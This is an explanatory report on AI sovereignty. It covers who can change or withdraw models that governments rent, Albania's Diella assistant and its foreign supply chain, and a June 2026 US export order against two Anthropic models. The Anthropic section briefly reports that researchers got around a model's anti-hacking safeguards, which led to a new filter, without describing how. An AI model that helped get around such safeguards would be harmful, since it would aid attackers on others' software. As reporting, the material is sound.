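# Who controls the AI that countries use but cannot inspect or host

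## Who can change or withdraw an AI system that a country rents

Governments use large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer citizens' questions, translate documents and help officials with paperwork. Few governments build these models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into two producer states, the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models, and dependent states, which include every other country to varying degrees. Almost all dependent states use the best models over the internet, on servers that belong to a foreign company. They in effect rent the models, and the owner can change the service or stop supplying it.

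A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The company that trains a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the company's service. With an open-weight model, the company lets anyone download the weights, under a licence that can still set conditions. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour.

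### The path of one request

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her tax ministry's website whether she can deduct childcare costs. The ministry's application puts a system prompt before her question. This is a set of standing instructions that she does not see, such as to discuss only tax and to reply in the national language. The application then sends both through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers and gets answers back. A cloud company's machines check the ministry's account and pass the request on. The model may run on those machines, under a contract between the cloud company and the model company, or on the model company's own. It produces an answer, a step that engineers call inference to distinguish it from training. The answer travels back the same way, often through a filter that blocks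 certain content.

At most points on this path, somebody outside the ministry can alter the answer or stop it.

| Point of control | Who can alter it | What the citizen may notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The ministry or its contractor; a model company that adds instructions of its own | A different tone, or a subject that the assistant now avoids |
| Filter | The ministry, the cloud company or the model company | Refusals and missing passages |
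| Model version | The model company | Different advice on the same question |
| Account | The cloud company or the model company | An error message |
| Network access | The cloud company, a telecoms operator, or a government that gives orders to either | A service that does not respond |

A ministry that uses a rented model to give childcare advice will notice within minutes if its account is closed or its connection is blocked. But if the provider changes a filter or the model version, the service can keep running while its advice changes, and the ministry may find out only when people complain. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes how this can happen even to a model that a country controlled at the start, because regular updates, further training on users' feedback and links to outside services gradually shift its behaviour. Preventing this takes monitoring tools and staff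 who can audit each update. Singh and Sengupta judge that India still lacks a coordinated way to govern models after release, despite its public spending on computing and models.

Some of these changes are deliberate. A company or government may want to change what the model treats as acceptable, true or fair to say, and can do so through prompts, training or filters. The general term for this is value tuning. Other changes are routine, such as when a company retires an old version. The company usually issues a deprecation notice with the shutdown date, and the ministry then has to move to a newer version whether or not it has tested it.

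A ministry that rents an AI model through a cloud company depends on both that company and the company that makes the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But buying the same model from a second cloud company gives a ministry only limited protection, because the model company can still withdraw it. When a US order led the American company Anthropic to take two of its models offline in June 2026, customers who reached them through the major cloud platforms all lost access at the same time because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the duty to comply fell on the model company.

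### Running a model and seeing inside it

Hosting means running a model on machines one controls. Inspection means examining the model's weights, training records, instructions or internal tests, not only its answers. A government can have either without the other.

The tax ministry in the example has neither. The same was true of the businesses and allied governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. They had the models' answers and a contract that usually gave them no remedy.

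A government can host a model whose origins it cannot examine. In the purest case, a company installs a closed model on the government's own servers and keeps the weights sealed. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, is a partial example, because the government's engineers could still test the finished model. It was built with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly rests on a proprietary Chinese base, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the report is right, a government could keep running such a model on its own machines while a company abroad held the records of what the base learned from, and how.

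In the reverse case, a country can inspect a model but does not host it. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a comparison of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and leading closed American models. They switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to see the most the models could do, which Britain's ministries could not have learned from an ordinary subscription. But Britain gained no power to keep the closed models running, because the companies hold the weights.

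Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. The Canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned version does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. Overall, Apertus is still far less capable than the best current models.

Hosting a model and inspecting it protect a country against different dangers. A country that hosts its model can keep running it despite a foreign order to disconnect, but it may also keep running a model with a bias it has no way to detect. The British testers were more able to find a fault in an American model than to do anything about it.

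### The four parties, and how few of them matter most

Control over the childcare answer is divided among four parties. The first is the provider, meaning the model company and any cloud company in between. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the provider owes legal duties to its shareholders, its creditors and its home government. The woman with the tax question is not among them, but the provider has a commercial reason to look after her, because a growing share of the American companies' revenue comes from abroad.

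The provider's government can override that reason, mainly through export control law, which lets it require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. The deploying government, whose ministry runs the assistant, picks the model, writes the system prompt and can switch the service off, but it can do little to restore a foreign model that has been withdrawn. The users signed no contract with the provider and often had no say in the choice of model.

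Very few governments have jurisdiction over a provider of frontier AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (August 2026 edition), the public page of the Center for a New American Security's index of national AI projects, puts 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index as showing that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) come from those two countries. The August edition says "virtually all" and gives no count, citing a public leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. On 22 November 2026, the top fifteen models on that leaderboard, Arena (2026), were all American, from Google, Meta and Anthropic. Votes on everyday chat are a rough guide to which model would serve a tax office best, but they leave little doubt about which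 countries the leading models come from.

The 90% figure needs more care. It dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled the underlying dataset from public records for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It includes about 500 machines and covers only 10–20% of global capacity, though they consider the split between countries broadly representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. It found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By that method, the two countries together have a little over four-fifths, and the American share is about seven times the Chinese.

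Both estimates describe where the machines are. Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. Location also does not show who controls a machine, because a data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and run a model from a third.

### Hubs that can block and watch

Concentration of this kind gives a state power over others. In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for coercion in two ways. It can cut an adversary off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect, or monitor the traffic that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for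 payments and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that carry them. In the childcare example, there is a chokepoint wherever someone can close the account or withdraw the model. There is also a surveillance risk, because the question may contain a citizen's income and family circumstances, and it travels to a foreign company's servers.

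Defences against surveillance may do nothing to stop a country from being cut off. CNAS (2026) recommended in April that American companies use confidential computing to address foreign governments' fears about their data. This technique lets a government query a model without exposing the data, even to the cloud company. A ministry that adopts it has dealt with much of the surveillance problem but is just as easy to cut off as before. CNAS acknowledged that fears of American access to data and of "kill switches" may be overblown.

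AI adds a power that the two effects do not capture. A state at a financial hub can block a payment or read the message about it, but whoever controls a model can change the advice it gives to every ministry that uses it, while everything appears to work as usual.

The theory predicts that coercion drives others to look for alternatives, and satellite navigation suggests that the possibility of coercion is enough. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its system and China built one. Their analogy is limited because Europe could build a satellite system once and maintain it, whereas the cost of training a frontier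 model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

### What governments mean by sovereignty, and what users need

Governments that want to escape this dependence usually call their goal "AI sovereignty". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) calls the concept "systematically underspecified". Some people mean self-sufficiency, which the brief describes as practically impossible, and others mean more say over parts of the supply chain. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI all sell sovereignty products that bring data or models closer to the customer, but Stanford HAI finds that these often change the form of the customer's dependence on the seller without ending it.

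Researchers also define AI sovereignty in different ways. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. The Center for a New American Security needs something it can count, so it limits its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) to projects in which a government gives material support to domestic computing, models or data for a stated national purpose. The index leaves out the most common form of dependence, contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial model through an API.

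Singh and Sengupta go furthest towards a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), computing (*C*), control over models (*M*) and the fit of models with local norms (*N*), and define sovereignty as the weighted sum

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*,

where the weights *w* reflect a government's priorities and add up to 1. The formula is meant for dividing a budget, and for that purpose a sum is reasonable. It is a poor measure of exposure. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 on data, computing and norms and only 0.1 on control over models would come out at 0.7, and its tax assistant would still stop on the day a foreign company withdrew the model.

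These definitions all concern the power of states and companies, but the woman with the childcare question needs accountability to local users. This means that the people a system affects can learn what it does, contest it, and make someone with power over it answer for it. If the assistant wrongly told her that she could claim the deduction and the ministry later fined her, she would need to find out that a model gave the advice and under what instructions. She would also need an official or a court that could cancel the fine. To stop the error, somebody must be able to compel whoever caused it to fix it. A national court can do that if the fault was in the ministry's own system prompt. But if a foreign company had changed the model the week before, the ministry could refund her and still be unable to find or reverse the cause.

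Moving control of an AI system closer to home helps with this only if the country's own government is answerable. Tanner and colleagues accept many of the reasons for seeking sovereignty, but warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism. Even a well-meaning ministry that hosts its own model can decline to publish the system prompt, or fail to give citizens a way to complain about the answers.

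## Albania's AI minister and the foreign services behind it

Albania runs an assistant called Diella, much like the imaginary tax ministry's, and in September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed it to the cabinet. Diella, named from the Albanian word for "sun", appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. According to Tirana Times (2025), Rama said it would oversee all public procurement, meaning everything the state buys from outside suppliers, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". In November 2026 his government was still preparing it for that work.

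### What Diella does on e-Albania

In practice, Diella works on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The portal offers 1,254 services, about 95% of all public services, according to *Digital Revolution in Albania*, a page on the official site of the EPC Tirana Summit, a European meeting held in the capital. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) develops and runs the portal, along with much of the state's other computing.

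AKSHI launched a text chatbot there in December 2023 with Microsoft's support. In January 2025 it added a voice, an animated figure and the name Diella. A third version lets people order documents by speaking, and covered 54 types of document from 45 services when the summit page was written. According to the same page, the first chatbot handled over a million questions and Diella handled 390,000 in its first few months. Fortune (2025) reported a total of about a million inquiries and documents for Diella, which may include the earlier chatbot's.

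The portal can work without Diella. AKSHI's systems have issued all public-service documents electronically since May 2022, well before the first chatbot. If the model behind Diella stopped working, people should still be able to fill in the forms themselves, though anyone who relied on spoken requests would find it harder.

### What the appointment changed

Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree naming Rama prime minister also made Rama directly responsible for the Diella software, according to Tirana Times. Parliament had little chance to question him about it. When the government presented Diella there on 18 September 2025, opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

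Little changed in practice. Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

The procurement system is behind schedule. Before Diella's launch, Mirlinda Karçanaj, then director of AKSHI, told Rutkowska, a researcher at the public servants' network Apolitical, that Albania would open an AI procurement platform by 2026 in partnership with the European Union and the World Bank. The platform would draft the terms of reference, which describe what the state wants to buy, then estimate costs and write a first evaluation of the bids. But in a speech on 17 November 2026, Rama said only that the government was ready to start building the system and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at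 every stage, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has been reported as giving two different dates for the first use of AI in tenders. In October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that she had promised it "within autumn". An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year.

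Rama has also reduced the role he claims for Diella. In 2025 the plan was for it to eventually handle all government procurement decisions, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. In the November speech, Rama said people would make the decisions, and he announced a second avatar, Gjon, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Even under this more cautious plan, the software could still have a good deal of influence, because an official who receives a finished evaluation, with scores and reasons, may change very little before signing it.

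### The supply chain, layer by layer

AKSHI does not appear to have trained its own language model for Diella. According to the news service SeeNews, Karçanaj said in a video that AKSHI had built the first chatbot through Azure OpenAI, a service on Microsoft's cloud that gives customers API access to OpenAI's models. The evidence for Diella itself is a little weaker. GovInsider describes Diella as built on Azure OpenAI and Microsoft models, but a commentary from Carleton University says only that this is "likely". The summit page credits Microsoft and OpenAI with supporting the government's AI projects, including Diella.

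Neither the summit page nor Karçanaj's interview identifies which model version Diella uses or which Azure region (group of data centres) handles its requests. The region helps determine which country's authorities can reach the servers, and an auditor would need the version to repeat a disputed answer. Neither source specifies how much notice Microsoft must give before it changes or ends the service.

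| Layer of Diella | Who could change or stop it | Notice Albania could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, and links to state registers | AKSHI and its contractors | None needed, since the decision is Albania's own |
| Face and voice | AKSHI, or an Albanian court | Court proceedings, in which the government can argue its case |
| Cloud account and content filters | Microsoft | Whatever its contract with Albania requires |
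| Language model | OpenAI, or Microsoft as the seller | Usually a shutdown date when a version retires; perhaps nothing when a filter or setting changes |
| Permission to supply the service abroad | The US government | Whatever the order allows, possibly none |

If Microsoft or OpenAI withdrew the model, AKSHI could connect Diella to another company's. That might be manageable for a help desk, but it would be much harder in the middle of a tender. If the planned system drafts specifications and evaluates bids, a sudden withdrawal could leave officials to finish the work by hand with a legal deadline approaching. After a change of version, two firms bidding for similar contracts a month apart might also be scored by different models.

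Albania depends on the same suppliers for other work. Karçanaj said AKSHI had spent a year with OpenAI and Microsoft building a tool that translates EU legislation and compares it with Albanian law. About 4,000 EU acts remained to be written into national law, and she expected this to take two years with the tool, compared with as many as seven in other countries. Microsoft was also helping to build a model that looks for tax fraud in electronic invoices. A dispute with Microsoft could therefore delay Albania's bid to join the EU as well as take its virtual minister offline.

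Other public bodies have similar arrangements. According to Microsoft, the Czech labour ministry's assistant, Eva, uses Azure OpenAI to answer questions and guide people through requests. Technology Record's *How AI is democratising public services* reports that Derby City Council in Britain has two chatbots built on the same service, which it hoped would handle a fifth of its phone conversations, and that the Canadian city of Burlington made its assistant with another Microsoft product. These examples come from a vendor and a trade magazine, so they don't show how many governments do this.

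### What a losing bidder could find out

Suppose the new system is running and a construction firm loses a road contract after Diella drafted the evaluation. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports Rama's promise that losing bidders will be able to check the records of the process one by one and by hand. Karçanaj promised detailed audit trails of any changes to the AI's output. If the government keeps both promises, the firm could see that Diella gave its bid 82 points and that an official then cut the score to 74. That would be a gain, because it would expose interference that corrupt officials prefer to hide.

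The firm would still not know why Diella gave it 82 points. To investigate, it would need the system prompt and the documents used in the evaluation, which AKSHI could hand over, and access to the same version of the model, which depends on Microsoft and OpenAI. If they had retired that version by the time of the appeal, nobody could rerun the evaluation. A rerun would show whether the score was stable but would not fully explain it. The firm's best remedy would be a fresh evaluation by people who had not seen Diella's, which Albania could arrange without a foreign company's help.

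So far the firm would be relying on statements by politicians and officials. By August 2026 the government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). EU membership, which the government hopes to achieve by 2030, might bring firmer rules. According to the Carleton commentary, the EU's AI Act would probably treat Diella as a high-risk system if Albania joined. That would depend on Diella's duties by then, since the Act classifies systems largely by their use.

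Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her likeness and has sought €1 million in damages. She says she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on e-Albania and nobody told her it would become a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

Shehu lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company involved in producing the avatar, and Rama. Bisha knew what had happened to her and whom to sue, but a bidder who suspected that a model update had lowered its score would have trouble establishing what had happened or whom to sue.

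### The investigation of AKSHI

Albania controls its part of Diella through AKSHI, an agency whose former leaders are under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a special court placed senior officials of the agency, including Karçanaj, under house arrest. SPAK, the prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, was then examining 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining state servers, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 it had investigated 19 tenders, with a combined maximum value of about €59 million. Some were state secrets, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

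Prosecutors allege that officials helped a criminal group to choose tender winners in advance, inflate prices and steer millions of euros to companies linked to two businessmen. They also allege kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project that IntelliNews summarised. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

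The allegations remain unproved. In mid-August the director, her deputy and two technology company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted any of them. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case later that month. The High Court has since replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a requirement to report to the judicial police twice a month. On 17 November 2026, the day Rama presented the new procurement system, Karçanaj was still under investigation, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

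For losing bidders, the most serious allegation is that firms were intimidated into dropping appeals. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They say that other firms also withdrew complaints under pressure. If they are right, these firms had a way to challenge the agency's decisions but were too frightened to use it, and better records of how an AI scored the bids would not have protected them.

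Rama's speech described Albanian procurement more favourably. He said that 31% of procedures in 2012 were direct negotiations without prior publication, compared with 2.4% in the past year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 drew only one bid, against 32.3% in the EU. These figures are evidence of more open competition on paper, but they do not rule out the scheme that prosecutors describe, because a tender can attract several bids even when officials have already picked the winner.

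The investigation weakens the idea that an AI system becomes accountable once a country's own officials control it. If Diella had been scoring bids during the period under investigation, the agency whose leaders are now accused of fixing tenders would have controlled its instructions. Moving the model from Microsoft's cloud to a server in Tirana would have given that agency more power over it. According to Alfapress's account of a *New York Times* article, critics have asked whether someone could program an AI minister to overlook certain evidence of corruption.

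The case also shows local institutions holding powerful people to account. SPAK prosecutors charged the head of AKSHI, a major state agency, and a court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested. Dr Hoxhaj, an academic in the *New York Times* article, said the government had not interfered. Accountability depended on a prosecution office that could investigate AKSHI from outside and on courts that could both restrain the suspects and limit the prosecutors.

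SPAK also had help from France, whose police arrested one of the two businessmen in July and whose investigators identified assets they believed had criminal origins. But countries cooperate in this way when they suspect a crime. If OpenAI updated its model and the new version happened to score a firm's bid lower, there would be no crime to investigate, and the firm would need an Albanian official willing to overrule the model.

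## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Albania can use an American language model only while the US government lets American companies supply it. Until June 2026, few customers had reason to think about that permission, because the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter imposing such controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on the market for three days. Anthropic took both models offline for all users, including Americans.

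### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff tried to break Fable's safeguards, along with testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. They spent thousands of hours on it in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

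Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in Washington after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for all customers. Its older models kept running.

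Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to exempt a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though Rasser dates its return to 30 June. Anthropic promised to restore access for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as it could.

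| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations on Lutnick's list, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

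### How export law reached a model that never left the country

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS can control something new by publishing a rule and taking public comments, but this is slow. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately.

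Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern specific buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic order covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that the article calls unprecedented.

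BIS could issue the order quickly because an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could check the provisions Commerce had cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that they fit the letter poorly. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses and with users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging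 technology essential to national security. It fits better, but Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

Under the deemed-export rule, § 734.13(b), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in a Texas office, for example, that counts as an export to India. Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends on what the user receives.

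Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The first, the model's weights, fits export law best because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them.

Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the two models themselves. Another reading is that Commerce might have been controlling the models' dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build.

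That leaves access to the running model, which is what Anthropic understood the order to cover. The legal case for the order is weakest here. A user types a question and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered remote use.

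Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to it resembles a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that it would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly than the regulations treat ordinary software. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This argument seems a good reading of the present rules, though a government that feared distillation could reasonably ask Congress to change them.

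On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court. It argued that Commerce had exceeded every legal authority it could have relied on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political weight. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

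Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion regained access because Anthropic had negotiated with the government. Rasser, discussing the case on 23 July, reported no ruling and called the law unsettled. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court, so the next company to receive such a letter will probably know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

Anthropic chose not to sue. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies a faster and better result than litigation, which is sensible advice for a company in Anthropic's position. But when a supplier cooperates instead of suing, its foreign customers' access depends on private talks between the supplier and the US government.

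### Two accounts of the security flaw

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. By Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

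Anthropic thought the problem was minor. On 12 June it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few simple software flaws that experts already knew about, and that other public models could find them too. Its longer account on 30 June added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said it had since tested at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also said CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

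Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked. The dispute is over whether this gave an attacker anything new, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. However, Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had much to gain from the result. The government did not explain its concern in the letter, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's findings.

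Officials still had reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic admits that no company can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and it expects someone eventually to find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If Amazon's researchers had found such a bypass three days after launch, a quick withdrawal would have been easy to defend. An order that gave the company 90 minutes and no specific explanation is much harder to defend.

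The settlement also changed the product. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When that happens, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A programmer in a foreign ministry who returned to Fable on 1 July was using a more restricted service, with new limits that came out of talks between Anthropic and American officials. Anthropic did announce the change, so the programmer could find out why the service now blocked certain requests.

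### What users abroad lost

The documented harm is fairly limited. Customers everywhere lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Legion, whose Canadian teams were among those affected, told the court that the loss was making it less viable as a business. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June, and the controls on Fable 5 applied to them until 30 June. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

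Foreign cyber defenders had to wait longer than American ones for Mythos 5, which returned first to organisations in the United States. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about its other partners, foreign and domestic. Christakis points out that nationality worked badly as a security test, because the order applied to a French or British expert protecting a hospital but not to a cybercriminal who was a US citizen. He argues that European banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators need models of this strength to fix security holes before attackers find them. He does not cite an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

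The order's clearest effect on governments was political. French politicians as far apart as Jordan Bardella on the right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated the shutdown as a lesson in dependence. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said it illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Allied leaders had little influence over the outcome. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, they met Donald Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France in mid-June but did not discuss the order.

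Christakis collected many of these reactions, and none concerns a public service that stopped working. The models were only three days old, so hardly any ministry could have built a service on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The same letter would do far more damage if it applied to a model that had been answering a tax office's questions for a year.

Other effects are still predictions. Rasser expects unpredictable American shutdowns to push companies and governments towards Chinese models, which cost less and are not far behind. RUSI expects more countries to build national models or rely on open-weight ones. A Lawfare commentary makes a similar argument and notes the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. They accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of traffic among the top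 models in 2026.

That striking rise began well before the order, so it is not evidence of what the order did. The sovereignty projects that RUSI mentions also began before the order, although the order may have won them more support. The European Commission's technology package and a British industry group's plan for a "fully sovereign" model appeared at around the same time as the shutdown, but projects of that size take more than a few weeks to prepare. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February.

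### Was it a kill switch?

In April, the Center for a New American Security had suggested that foreign fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown. Two months later, the French MP Philippe Latombe said the order had proved the doubters wrong. Rozenshtein, an American law professor, described the order's practical effect as a global kill switch.

Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, disagrees with the European version of this claim. He accepts that the order may have been disproportionate, or even an attempt to punish Anthropic, but he sees no sign that Washington was targeting Europe. Officials reportedly first asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When that failed, they had no obvious legal way to force a withdrawal inside the United States. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad.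 The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing what companies produce, and no agency can recall AI software the way a regulator might recall a drug.

The government may have wanted a safety measure and used export control, the wrong tool, because it was available immediately. On this reading, the order mentions foreign nationals because export controls apply to foreigners. In the 1990s the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home. Americans also lost access to the models, which would be strange if the order was meant as a weapon against Europe.

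This is a convincing account of what officials wanted on 12 June, but it fits later events less well. After 26 June, approved American organisations had Mythos 5 again while foreign partners were still waiting. The exemption for foreign employees suggests that Commerce cared more about which organisations it trusted than about individuals' nationalities, but it trusted American organisations first.

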